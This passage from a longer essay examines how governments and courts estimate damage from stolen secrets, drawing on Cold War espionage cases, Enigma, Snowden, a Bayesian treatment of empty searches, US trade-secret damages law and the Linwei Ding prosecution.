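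Neither side in the old quarrel could see the Soviet files. German Goncharov, who had worked at the main Soviet weapons institute since the 1950s, drew on papers in the Russian Presidential Archive that foreign scholars cannot consult. His *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction* (1997) compares the American and Soviet programs. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) compares Goncharov's findings with the two sides' claims.

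Bethe was right about the design. Soviet scientists worked without success until early 1954 on the "tube", their version of the classical Super. Teller was right about what Fuchs had disclosed, which included radiation implosion, although Fuchs told the FBI that he had not passed it on. Soviet scientists in the late 1940s did not see what the idea could do, and neither did Teller until 1951, so the disclosure gave the Soviet Union little direct benefit. An assessor who considered only whether the secret had got out would have rated the loss very high.

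The Soviet program came close to running an experiment on whether the American secrets helped. After Fuchs handed over a description of the classical Super in 1948, the government set up two groups to study the hydrogen bomb. It gave the intelligence to the group under Yakov Zeldovich and withheld it from the group under Igor Tamm, which included the young Andrei Sakharov. Sakharov came up with a different design, the "layer cake", which became the first Soviet hydrogen bomb in August 1953. The success of the group without the intelligence fits Bethe's view that the American material was a poor guide, though two groups are too few to prove much and Sakharov was exceptionally talented.

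The intelligence still mattered because it got the Soviet Union interested in the hydrogen bomb. In the summer of 1949 the scientists recommended going ahead, but Beria did nothing until Truman's announcement appeared in the newspapers. He then asked for draft decrees, which Stalin signed in February 1950.

In 1990 some American experts offered another explanation for the Soviet success, that Soviet scientists might have worked out the secret from the fallout of American tests, according to the New York Times' *Spy's Role in Soviet H-Bomb Now Discounted* (1990). Documents released since then make this unlikely, because scientists who had copied the principle from American fallout would have known that the Americans used it. In November 1955, shortly before testing their own version of the American design, Kurchatov, Khariton and others wrote to the Soviet leadership that they did not know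 whether the Americans had discovered the same principle, but thought it probable from the size of the American explosions.

### The Farewell documents

In 1981 and early 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the part of the KGB that collected foreign technology, gave French intelligence several thousand KGB documents. The French called him Farewell and shared the material with the United States. Assessors, who rarely see the other side's records, now had the KGB's own accounts of what it had stolen. The US government used these records in a public report, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985).

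Soviet ministries that built weapons sent requests for Western technology to a central commission, which passed them to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. The commission then recorded which requests the collectors had met and how much money the ministries said the material had saved them. The ministries made more than 3,500 requests a year, and the collectors met roughly a third of them. In the best-known entry, the Soviet aviation and radar industries estimated that documents about the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years of development and 35 million roubles.

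These records showed what the Soviet Union wanted, what it received and which factories got it, details that assessors could otherwise only guess at. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the case, later wrote that the scale of the collection confirmed his worst fears, so assessments made without the documents had probably been too low.

The figures for savings are much weaker evidence. To calculate a saving, a ministry had to estimate what it would have spent working alone, and it had reason to exaggerate. A large saving pleased the commission, justified the ministry's next request and made the collectors look good, so nobody involved gained by reporting that stolen material had gone unused. "Met" meant that something had arrived, not that an engineer had used it. Many of the documents were also unclassified, so the total measures the benefit of Western technology rather than the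 damage from stolen secrets.

American deception also made Soviet records less reliable. According to Weiss, the Americans used the Soviet list of wanted technology to supply faulty computer chips and flawed designs. Soviet officials would have recorded a defective chip as a request met. Most of this happened after the years that the 1985 figures cover, but it shows how such records can count harmful acquisitions as successes.

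### Germany's reviews of Enigma

The most damaging errors in an assessment can be those that wrongly reassure, and the clearest example comes from the Second World War. The German armed forces encrypted radio messages with Enigma, a machine whose settings changed regularly. Polish mathematicians had broken it in the 1930s, and from mid-1941 British codebreakers read much of the traffic between German headquarters and the U-boats, the submarines that were sinking merchant ships in the Atlantic.

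Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, noticed that convoys were steering around them. In September 1941 a British submarine surprised several U-boats at a remote meeting place in the Cape Verde Islands. Dönitz asked more than once whether the enemy was reading his messages. The naval communications service investigated and told him that Enigma was secure.

The German reviewers were careful. Their codebreakers were reading one of the Allied convoy ciphers, and early in 1943 the Germans compared Allied reports of U-boat positions with what the Allies could have learned without breaking Enigma. They concluded that radar and sightings could explain all but two or three doubtful cases. But the Allies tried to provide such explanations. Before attacking a ship they had found through Enigma, they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft for its crew to see. A sighting was then about equally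 likely whether or not Enigma was broken. The Germans therefore had only weak evidence that Enigma was secure, but they treated it as proof.

They also relied too much on the enormous number of possible settings. The British didn't need to try them all, because they had captured key documents, built machines to speed up the search, and exploited predictable phrases in the messages. The people who judged the cipher had also chosen it and run it, so admitting that it had failed meant admitting their own mistake.

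Precautions did more good than the reviews. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using an improved Enigma with a fourth rotor, and the British could not read most of their traffic for about ten months, until they broke that version as well. Germany never found out during the war, and the public learned of the codebreaking only in the 1970s. Germany had estimated no loss, but a large share of the U-boats' messages was read for most of the last four years of the war.

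### The Walker ring and a defector

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling the Soviet Union the keys to American naval ciphers in the late 1960s. He later recruited a friend, his brother and his son. The FBI arrested him in May 1985. He eventually told investigators what he had sold but could not tell them what the Soviet Union had done with it. A navy that stops using a compromised key protects its future messages, but it still has to find out whether an enemy recorded and read the old ones.

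Vitaly Yurchenko, a senior KGB officer who defected in Rome in August 1985, told American interrogators that the KGB considered the Walker ring the most important operation in its history, and that the ring had helped the Soviet Union decipher more than a million messages. William Studeman, the director of naval intelligence, drew on Yurchenko's account when he described the damage to a federal court in 1986. He said that the ring's material could have been decisive for the Soviet side in a war, a graver assessment than the Navy had first given in public.

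Yurchenko had not run Walker himself, so he was passing on what colleagues had told him. In November 1985 he walked out of a Washington restaurant and returned to Moscow, claiming that the CIA had kidnapped and drugged him. He seems unlikely to have been a plant, though some Americans concluded that he was. He had also given the Americans information that exposed two genuine Soviet sources, Edward Lee Howard, formerly of the CIA, and Ronald Pelton, formerly of the NSA. An intelligence service would rarely give up two sources to mislead an enemy about an operation that was already over.

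After the Cold War, Boris Solomatin, who headed the KGB's Washington station when Walker first offered his services, and his deputy Oleg Kalugin both confirmed that the ring had been extremely valuable. They had helped recruit Walker and could expect some of the credit, but their accounts agree with Yurchenko's that the Soviet Union understood the material and used it. None of the three could show what would have happened without it, because the war in which it would have mattered most never took place.

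Walker's arrest also made an earlier loss look more serious. In January 1968 North Korea captured the USS *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, with cipher machines aboard. The United States kept using machines of the same types and relied on changing the keys, as it did after the EP-3 landed in China in 2001. But Walker was just starting to supply the keys, and the machines and keys together were far more dangerous than either alone. An assessor looking only at the ship's capture could not have known this.

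### How large the errors were

| Case | Estimate at the time | Later evidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | One to two years saved (Dean); at least 18 months (Joint Committee) | About one year (Kovalchuk and colleagues); six months to two years (History Today); up to about three years (Holloway's book) | Small; 18 months is a fair middle figure but not a minimum |
| Hydrogen bomb | Possibly a large head start (Teller); nothing useful (Bethe) | Fuchs passed on the key idea, but his material did not yield a workable design | Teller too high; Bethe close, but he missed the effect on Soviet interest |
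| Farewell | Soviet ministries' own figures, including five years saved on the F-18 material | No independent check on the savings | Probably too high for savings; earlier Western estimates of the scale too low |
| Enigma | No loss | The Allies read much of the U-boat traffic | Complete, in the reassuring direction |
| Walker | Serious but manageable | More than a million messages deciphered, according to Yurchenko | Too low at first; effect in a war unknown |

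Five cases are too few to show how often damage assessments are right. They are also an unusual selection, because an estimate can be checked only if somebody discovers the compromise and the other side's evidence later becomes public. This leaves out thefts that nobody has noticed, for which the victim's estimate is still zero, as Germany's was. The true share of assessments that underestimate the damage may be much larger than one or two in five.

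The Soviet evidence also came from people with a stake in it. The Russian foreign intelligence service released wartime documents on the American bomb in 1992. The Nuclear Weapon Archive suggests that it was trying to repair its reputation after the failed coup of August 1991, and a service with that motive would choose papers that showed how much its spies had delivered. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists then printed both sides of the dispute over credit for the first Soviet bomb. *Dividing the glory of the fathers* (1993) contained material from Colonel Vladimir Barkovsky, an intelligence veteran. Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, denied that intelligence officers rather than physicists were responsible for the bomb.

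Statements against a speaker's interest are stronger evidence. Khariton admitted that his laboratory had copied the American design, though this made his own achievement look smaller. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* reports that Vyacheslav Trubnikov, a senior official of the Russian foreign intelligence service, insisted that the physicists had done most of the work. He was also denying a report that a leading Western scientist had passed secrets to the KGB, so he may have had other reasons to play down the spies. But his account and Khariton's describe much the same history, in which the stolen design removed some of the risk and the physicists still had to build the industry that could use it.

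## Worst-case and probability-weighted assessments

The historians who checked Cold War estimates had decades and the other side's papers, but a government that has just lost secrets must decide within days or months whether to cancel operations, replace equipment or warn people. It usually doesn't know whether an adversary has any of the secrets. It can make a worst-case assessment, which assumes that an adversary has everything the intruder could have reached, or a probability-weighted assessment, which counts each possible loss in proportion to how likely it is, given the evidence.

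### Two reviews of the Snowden documents

The Defense Department made a worst-case assessment after the Snowden leak. It reviewed all 1.5 million documents "out of an abundance of caution", in the words of the House Intelligence Committee, to find the greatest damage their loss could do.

The department assumed the worst only about who had the documents, and it still had to judge which of them mattered. By June 2016 it had singled out 13 items of concern, eight of them related to military capabilities that censors have blacked out. The committee wrote that American troops would face more risk in a future conflict "if the Russian or Chinese governments have access to this information." The department's method left open whether they did. This approach suits an army because it can often change a war plan without knowing who has read it. The Defense Intelligence Agency (2013) sent its task force's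 first report to the armed services and the regional commands, which could make such changes.

The intelligence agencies did much less. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center had sorted the documents into three tiers, and it assessed only the first, those that the media had published in whole or in part. It reported in installments, and the one covering the first eight months of 2015 is dated April 2016. In late May 2016 that work was still going on, and the agencies had no plan to assess the other two tiers. The second tier held documents that were probably copied along with the published ones. The definition of the third is redacted, but that tier presumably held the rest.

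The House Intelligence Committee complained that the damage assessment on Snowden could not be "a complete accounting of the damage". It also said that, unlike earlier assessments, this one did not examine his motives, consider whether he was a foreign agent or recommend better security. The second complaint is harder to answer because Directive 732 requires assessors to identify foreign involvement and make recommendations. If the committee's description is accurate, the agencies did not follow their own rules.

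Assessors have good reason to start with the published documents. Once a newspaper prints a secret, any foreign intelligence service can read it, so assessors can look for real effects, such as a target who stops using a phone. They can only imagine the effects of an unpublished document. Also, few people are qualified to do this work, and many of them would otherwise be repairing the damage.

Ignoring the second and third tiers is different from weighting them by probability. Suppose the three tiers would do 100, 400 and 2,000 units of harm if an adversary had them, and the chances of that are 100, 50 and 5 per cent. The worst-case total is 2,500. The probability-weighted total is 100 + 200 + 100, or 400. Assessing only the first tier would count 100 and miss three-quarters of the expected harm. These figures are invented, and the real ones might support the agencies' decision to ignore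 the other tiers. The agencies could have found out by assessing a sample from each.

Another task force did assess material it could not read. It reviewed the documents that Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave to WikiLeaks. Julian Assange, the site's founder, was threatening to release the contents of an encrypted "insurance file". According to Jason Leopold of BuzzFeed News, the task force found that the file probably held nothing it had not already reviewed.

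### What the repairs cost

The House Intelligence Committee wrote in its *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to mitigate the damage and would eventually spend billions. It called this a conservative estimate.

According to the full review, nobody had estimated the total cost to all the intelligence agencies. The closest estimate was a mid-2015 study of what the NSA and CIA would spend in the 2016 and 2017 financial years to recover the interception capabilities that the disclosures had damaged. Censors removed the amount, so outsiders cannot check it. The study left out spending in other years, damaged relations with foreign governments and companies, staff time spent on the response, and the cost of better security.

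Repair costs are also a poor measure of harm, because the victim decides how much to repair. An agency that assumes the worst will replace more systems and report a higher cost, even if no adversary has opened a file.

### "Compromise cannot be ruled out"

The US military has rules for judging a suspected loss quickly when it involves encryption keys. One key can protect a large volume of messages, and DCSA's *COMSEC Access Briefing* (2021), which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency wrote for people who handle such material, warns that a loss of this kind "may never be detected". In the U.S. Air Force's *Reporting COMSEC Incidents* (1995), the evaluator has to choose one of three verdicts:

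- **Compromise:** the material is irretrievably lost, or the evidence clearly proves that it was available to an unauthorized person.
- **Compromise cannot be ruled out:** the material could have been available to an unauthorized person, but there is no clear proof that it was.
- **No compromise:** the evidence clearly proves that it was not available to any unauthorized person.

The middle category is very wide because the other two require clear proof. It can include both a 2 per cent chance and a 90 per cent chance.

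Officials must decide before they know much. A unit has four hours to report an incident involving a key in current use. The "controlling authority", the office that manages that set of keys, then has 24 hours to evaluate the report or respond to it. The investigating officer's report isn't due for 15 days.

The Air Force treats the evaluation and the recovery as separate actions, so a verdict that compromise cannot be ruled out does not by itself oblige the authority to replace the key. The authority can leave the key in use if it thinks that replacing it is unwarranted or not feasible. It can also replace a key as a precaution after the first report and later decide that there was no compromise. This separation is wise because officers would otherwise have a reason to delay replacing a key, if that meant admitting a compromise, or to avoid the verdict, if it forced a replacement.

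After a compromise, the authority can also order a review of messages already sent with the old key. The unit identifies the messages the key protected and notifies their senders, and commanders then change their operations where necessary. Reviewing voice calls is usually impractical, so the Air Force tells users to make a worst-case assumption and treat every conversation they held while the key was in effect as possibly compromised. Another U.S. Air Force instruction requires controlling authorities to keep accurate records of each network of key users so that they can assess a compromise and recover from it.

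The Navy later dropped the middle category from its definitions. Its manual for handling keys, *EKMS-1E* (2017), defines only "compromise" and "no compromise". Evaluators choose between them on the preponderance of the evidence, meaning whichever is more likely. The manual still mentions the old category in an instruction about photographs of keys.

The change matters when someone with access to keys goes missing. Air Force evaluators would normally say that compromise could not be ruled out, while Navy evaluators say "no compromise" unless there is evidence of theft, loss or defection. Both services require an inventory of everything the person could have reached, so the immediate response is much the same. But the Navy's record no longer shows any doubt. Read literally, its standard records a 40 per cent chance of exposure as "no compromise", and a commander who would take precautions at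 that level of risk needs to know that.

### Words for likelihood

Intelligence analysts have a finer scale. In ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, the Director of National Intelligence requires them to express likelihood with one of two sets of seven terms:

| Term | Equivalent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
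| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Possible" and "cannot be ruled out" are not on the list, since either could mean anything from 1 to 99 per cent.

Analysts must keep likelihood apart from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. Two analysts may both say there is a roughly even chance that a theft occurred, one because she has strong evidence on both sides and the other because he has no evidence, but only the first can have high confidence in that judgement. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. When the CIA's task force assessed "with moderate confidence" that WikiLeaks did not have the Gold folder,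 it told readers how good its evidence was but not how likely it thought WikiLeaks was to have the folder.

Analysts must consider alternatives when an improbable event could have a large impact, state any assumption a judgement depends on, and explain what would follow if the assumption were wrong. An assessor can follow these rules and still assume the worst, as long as the assumption is clear to readers. The EP-3 team did this when it assumed that China would fully exploit everything on the team's list.

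### How much it means to find nothing

If investigators search for signs of a theft and find none, how much this should reassure them depends on detection coverage, the probability that a theft would have left a trace they would find.

If a theft occurred in 100 of 1,000 cases like this one, the starting probability is 10 per cent. If detection coverage is 60 per cent, investigators find traces in 60 of the thefts and miss the other 40. They find nothing in the 900 cases without a theft. Of the 940 cases in which they find nothing, 40 are thefts, or 4.3 per cent.

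To get the general formula, write p for the starting probability, or prior, and d for detection coverage. A theft that investigators miss has probability p(1 − d), and no theft at all has probability 1 − p. The probability of theft after a search that finds nothing, called the posterior, is the first of these divided by their sum:

posterior = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

With a prior of 10 per cent and coverage of 20 per cent, an empty search lowers the probability to 8.2 per cent. With no coverage, it stays at 10 per cent, because investigators would have found nothing either way. In the notation used earlier for a rival's products, the likelihood ratio of an empty search is 1 − d, where d is the coverage.

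The formula assumes that innocent activity never looks like theft, but it often does. If one innocent case in five would have produced something suspicious, a completely clean search is somewhat less likely without a theft than the formula assumes, and the posterior probability of theft in the 60 per cent example rises from 4.3 to 5.3 per cent.

Choosing d is harder than the arithmetic, because it has to be the search's coverage against the kind of thief in question. The NSA's traffic alarms had almost no coverage against an administrator like Snowden. Anyone able to get into a well-guarded system is also likely to be better than average at hiding. Investigators tend to use their tools' test results for d, which makes an empty search look more reassuring than it is. The German reviewers of Enigma made a similar mistake when they took weak evidence of its security for proof.

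### When a precaution is worth its cost

An assessor who has a probability can work out whether a precaution is worth taking. Let L be the loss if an adversary has the material and the victim does nothing. Let r be the share of that loss the precaution would avoid, and C its cost. With p now standing for the current probability, after any search, the precaution is worth taking on average when

p × r × L > C

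Dividing both sides by r × L gives the threshold, C / (r × L). If L is 1,000 and a precaution that costs 30 would avoid half the loss, the threshold is 30 / 500, or 6 per cent. The table applies this threshold to the 10 per cent prior after searches that found nothing.

| Detection coverage | Probability of theft after the search | Expected saving | Act at a cost of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50 | Yes |
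| 20% | 8.2% | 41 | Yes |
| 43% | 6% | 30 | Break-even |
| 60% | 4.3% | 21 | No |
| 90% | 1.1% | 5 | No |

The prior, the loss, the precaution and the investigators' finding are the same in every row. Only the quality of the records differs, and it determines whether the precaution is worth taking. A victim with poor logs has to pay for precautions that a victim with good logs can skip, so part of the cost of poor logging arises only after an incident.

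A likelihood term alone would not be enough for a decision like this. The threshold of 6 per cent falls inside "very unlikely", which covers 5 to 20 per cent. A reader who learns only that theft is very unlikely cannot tell whether the precaution would save an average of 25 or 100. Assessors should also give the probability, or at least say whether they think it is above or below the threshold.

Assessors may also be unsure of the coverage. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the logs were working, with 80 per cent coverage, and that the intruder had switched them off. She should use the average coverage, 40 per cent, which gives a posterior of 6.3 per cent and a reason to act. If she had trusted the logs, she would have calculated 2.2 per cent and done nothing.

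### The case for assuming the worst

Some harm is irreversible. If a foreign service arrests an informant, no later correction to the assessment will help him. This is a good reason to use a very large L, but it does not by itself justify treating p as 100 per cent, since the formula already accounts for the size of the loss. A stronger argument for assuming the worst is that precautions lose value while the victim investigates, because an adversary who has the material is using it. If a delay of six months cut r from a half to a quarter in the example above, the threshold would double to 12 per cent, and a precaution that was worth taking on the first day at 10 per cent would no longer be worthwhile.

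Probability-weighted estimates can also be too low because intruders choose what to take. Suppose a system holds 1,000 files, one worth 900 and the others 0.1 each, and an intruder copied 100 of them. An assessor who treats every file as equally likely to have been copied expects a loss of about 100. But an intruder who was looking for the valuable file would have taken it, and the loss would be about 910. Even an intruder who copies at random may give the files to an intelligence service that knows which one to read first. Unless an assessor has evidence about how the intruder chose, the assessor should assume something close to the worst case for the most valuable items.

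The hardest problem for the probability-weighted method is choosing the prior, because nobody knows how often suspected thefts are real. Undetected thefts never enter the statistics. In the row with 60 per cent coverage, a prior of 10 per cent gives a posterior of 4.3 per cent, below the threshold, but a prior of 20 per cent gives 9.1 per cent, above it. Two competent assessors could easily disagree by that much, and an official who dislikes a precaution can choose a prior low enough to rule it out.

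An assessor can simplify the problem by calculating the break-even prior first. With 60 per cent coverage it is about 14 per cent, so she only has to decide whether the starting probability was above or below that. Sometimes the answer will be obvious, and when it isn't, the point of disagreement will at least be clear. The worst-case assumption also relies on a probability, which it sets at 100 per cent.

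### The case against it

Worst-case assessments can waste effort. A task force of more than 200 people spent months on military files that, as far as the public record shows, may never have left Hawaii.

The cost of responding to false alarms adds up. Suppose an agency faces 100 suspected thefts, each with a 5 per cent chance of being real, and spends 30 on the same precaution each time. It spends 3,000 in total and avoids 2,500 in losses on average. The policy loses money even though each precaution costs little compared with the damage from a real theft. Staff who have rebuilt their systems after several false alarms may also respond more slowly to the next warning.

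Officials who always report the largest possible harm also lose credibility. In December 2005 the New York Times reported that the NSA was monitoring calls and emails inside the United States without warrants. The White House had warned the paper of grave consequences, and the editors had held the story for a year. The NSA then wrote a top-secret damage assessment, which The Intercept (2015) found among Snowden's files. The agency concluded that the story could lead terrorists to try to evade detection, but it gave no specific example of an investigation that had suffered. The lack of examples is weak evidence that no harm occurred, because a suspect who stops using the phone leaves little to cite, but the assessment fell well short of what the White House had predicted.

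The Snowden assessments had the same weakness in public. The Defense Intelligence Agency called the damage "grave", but the South China Morning Post reported that the government refused to release any supporting details. Few people inside the government could check either. According to a court declaration quoted by VICE News, only task force members who had signed a nondisclosure agreement could open the task force's reports. Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, wrote in *How Much Harm Did Snowden Do?* (2014) that outsiders could hardly make a fair assessment of the harm, and that insiders might find it difficult too, "for converse reasons". He didn't elaborate, but people who have spent careers protecting a secret may well overrate its importance.

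An assessor who derives L from a document's classification label will often get it wrong, whichever method she uses for p. Sanchez cited a formal review in which the intelligence agencies found that they did not use terms such as "grave damage" consistently. He also quoted Dennis Blair, who acknowledged in January 2009, shortly before he became Director of National Intelligence, that there was "a great deal of over-classification".

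### Where the two methods agree

An assessor who assumes the worst case sets p at 100 per cent and so, in the running example, recommends any precaution that costs less than 500. One who weights by probability and estimates p at 4.3 per cent recommends any that costs less than about 21. They disagree only about precautions that cost between those two amounts, and that range narrows to nothing as the estimated probability of theft approaches 100 per cent.

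Worst-case and probability-weighted assessments can support the same decision when a compromise is known or the response costs little. Nobody disputed the need to assess the Snowden documents that had been published. Encryption keys also cause little argument, because replacing one usually costs far less than the messages it protects are worth. Withdrawing officers from Beijing cost the CIA much more, but the agency knew that intruders had copied a large part of the relevant database, so either method could have led to the same decision.

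A victim can take the easy precautions immediately and keep investigating before deciding on the more burdensome ones. It can also narrow the disputed range of damage before a compromise by making its secrets easy to replace. The US had done this with its encryption keys, but the CIA had not done it with its hacking tools.

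## Putting a price on stolen trade secrets whose use is unproven

A government agency can reasonably spend money on precautions when there is a 10 per cent chance that an adversary has its secrets, but a company cannot collect damages for a 10 per cent chance of loss. In an American civil case, it has to show that the facts it relies on are more likely than not to be true. If there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival used its design and thereby cost it $10 million, it can win the whole $10 million. If the chance is 40 per cent, it gets nothing, although its expected loss is $4 million.

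A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the main federal law for suing over one, a person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it improperly, disclosing it or using it. An owner can therefore win by proving improper copying, but most of the money may depend on proving use.

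### What an owner can claim

The Act allows damages for "actual loss caused by the misappropriation". This usually means lost profits, so the owner must show that it would have made certain sales without the theft. A thief who copied the files but never opened them has not taken any sales from the owner. Once a secret is published, however, it is no longer secret, and the owner can claim its lost value without tracing each reader.

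The owner can also claim unjust enrichment, the thief's gain from the theft, as long as it isn't already counted in the actual loss. The obvious measure is the thief's profit from using the secret. The National Law Review lists others that courts may consider, including what a prudent investor would have paid for the secret and what it cost to develop. These two are attractive to an owner with little evidence of use, who can estimate them without knowing what the thief did.

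Instead of these damages, a court can award a reasonable royalty, roughly what the thief would have paid for a licence. The Act ties the royalty to "unauthorized disclosure or use", so on a plain reading someone who only copied the files owes no royalty. The congressional committee behind the Act also preferred other remedies, according to IPWatchdog's *Available Remedies under the DTSA* (2016). If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add exemplary damages of up to twice the award, but these are zero if the award is zero.

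An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, suits unproven use much better. The Act allows injunctions against threatened as well as actual misappropriation, and a court can order a defendant to take steps to protect the secret, such as returning files. The National Law Review describes a case in which an employee planned to use his old employer's data to win over its customers from a new job. The court barred him from using the data or approaching the customers.

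The owner still needs evidence of a threat. A court can't restrict someone's new job merely because of what he knows, and Mitchell Williams, a law firm, says judges are reluctant to grant injunctions that would keep a person out of work. The court may also have to estimate how long the defendant would have needed to discover the secret lawfully, the same head start that assessors of Soviet and Chinese weapons tried to measure. An injunction works only against someone the owner has identified and the court can reach, so it is of little use against a foreign intelligence service.

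### Avoided development cost

Some of the largest awards come from a form of unjust enrichment called avoided costs, the money the thief saved by not doing the research. American appeals courts disagree about when an owner can collect them.

TriZetto, which makes software for health insurers, proved that its former contractor Syntel had used its trade secrets to compete with it. The jury awarded $285 million for the development costs Syntel had avoided. In May 2023 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld the finding against Syntel but threw out the award, as Gibson Dunn (2023) reported. The judges accepted that owners can recover avoided costs in principle, but not "in this specific case". Bays reads the ruling as requiring evidence that the theft reduced the secret's value. TriZetto still had its secrets and was still selling its software,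 and an injunction barred Syntel from further use of the secrets.

A second trial on damages ended in a $70 million judgment for lost profits, according to *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)?*, a commentary by the law firm Farella. The firm says that the Fifth and Seventh Circuits still allow avoided costs as damages. Yoo (2026), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, concludes that the Second Circuit limited the reach of its own opinion, so the split between the circuits may be narrower than it looks.

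The Seventh Circuit's leading case shows that even limited use can support damages. Employees of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, downloaded thousands of documents about medical-records software made by Epic Systems, and Tata prepared a spreadsheet comparing Epic's product with its own. In 2020 the court upheld $140 million in damages, under Wisconsin law rather than the federal Act, because the jury could infer that the comparison had saved Tata research. The trial judge had already struck out another $100 million for other uses of Epic's documents because the evidence did not support those uses. Epic had to show that Tata had used the information in some way, but not that Tata had put it into a finished product.

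The argument for awarding avoided costs is that a thief who skips years of research has gained something even if his product fails. An award based only on profits would let him keep that gain without paying for it. But the owner's research budget is a poor measure of what the thief saved, since he might have found a cheaper method or never attempted the work. The award also charges him for all of the research, even if an injunction lets him use it for only a few months. The Second Circuit's approach is better where an injunction has worked. Where a thief has spread the secret too widely for any court order to contain it, avoided costs may be the only realistic measure left.

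### One theft, several prices

Suppose a battery company spends $50 million developing a new coating. An engineer copies the files and joins a rival, which then sells $100 million worth of batteries with a similar coating. If the rival used the files, it took customers who would have brought the owner $6 million in profit, and made another $4 million in profit from customers the owner would never have had. A fair licence would have cost 5 per cent of sales. Developing the coating independently would have cost the rival $40 million.

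| Measure | If the owner proves use | If it proves only copying |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | $6 million | Nothing |
| Actual loss plus the rival's extra profit | $10 million | Nothing |
| Reasonable royalty | $5 million | Nothing |
| Avoided development cost | $40 million, where the court allows it | Probably nothing |
| Injunction | An order to stop | An order, if there is evidence of a threat |
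| Loss at a criminal sentencing, based on development cost | $50 million | Up to $50 million |

If use is proven, the owner could collect $5 million or $40 million for the same theft, depending on the measure and the court. Exemplary damages could raise the $40 million to $120 million if the theft was wilful. If only copying is proven, the civil awards mostly fall to zero, but the criminal figure can stay the same.

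### Loss in a criminal sentence

Federal law has two main crimes for this kind of theft. Theft of trade secrets requires intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and either intent to injure the owner or knowledge that the theft will do so. Economic espionage requires intent to benefit a foreign government, or knowledge that the theft will do so. For either crime, prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone used the secret. Attempts carry the same penalties as completed thefts, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), and a company convicted of trade-secret theft can be fined up to three times the secret's value.

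Federal judges start from sentencing guidelines, which recommend longer terms as the "loss" rises. The guidelines define loss as the greater of actual loss and intended loss, a rule that the US Sentencing Commission moved from the commentary into the guideline itself in November 2024. Intended loss is the financial harm that the defendant purposely sought to inflict, even if that harm was unlikely or impossible. An engineer arrested while taking stolen secrets to a rival's office can therefore receive a long sentence based on the loss he intended, even if nobody used the secrets.

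The judge needs only a reasonable estimate. In *United States v. Shi* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out the options for trade secrets, including the cost of developing the information and the reduction in its value because of the crime. These two amounts can differ greatly. The battery company's $50 million of research measures what the secret was worth, but the reduction in value may be close to nothing because the company still has its coating.

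The word "purposely", which the commission added in 2015, makes intended loss harder to prove. A thief may want to get rich without wanting the owner to lose money, for example if he plans to sell in a country where the owner has no customers. A conviction for theft of trade secrets doesn't prove that he wanted the owner to lose money, because it is enough that he knew the owner would suffer some injury.

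### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied company documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. They described the chips, networks and software in the supercomputers that Google uses to train AI models. According to Courthouse News, the government counted 1,255 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages, and built its case on 105 of the documents. Investigators knew what Ding had copied but disagreed with him about what he had done with it, which was roughly the reverse of the NSA's position after Snowden.

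Ding had also founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to build systems for training large AI models. A Zhisuan document from November 2023 referred to experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. This is good evidence that he hoped to profit from what he knew, but it doesn't show that he ever opened the files to do so.

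At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyer told the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reported. He said the government was asking jurors to speculate about plans that Ding never carried out. The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026) reported that his lawyers later said the jury had not found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets proven, which would leave 15.

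In August 2026 the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions but upheld the theft convictions. He ruled that the evidence could not show that Ding knew or intended, when he uploaded the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Much of the evidence about Ding's plans in China dated from after the uploads. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

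The two sides then argued about loss. Prosecutors asked for 70 months in prison. Ding's lawyers said the guidelines recommended zero to six months, because Google had suffered no actual loss and prosecutors could not show that he meant to harm it financially. They cited Chhabria's earlier finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company started, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Soha's Vietnamese report *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc* said the probation office also proposed at most six months.

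On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months. The judge said that a range of zero to six months understated the seriousness of the crime, which suggests that he had accepted the defence's range, or something near it, and then gone above it. He described a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". This is consistent with his earlier remark, since someone can take files methodically and still be hopeless at exploiting them. A judge can therefore treat a theft as serious without finding a large loss, although the sentence was still about a sixth of what prosecutors wanted.

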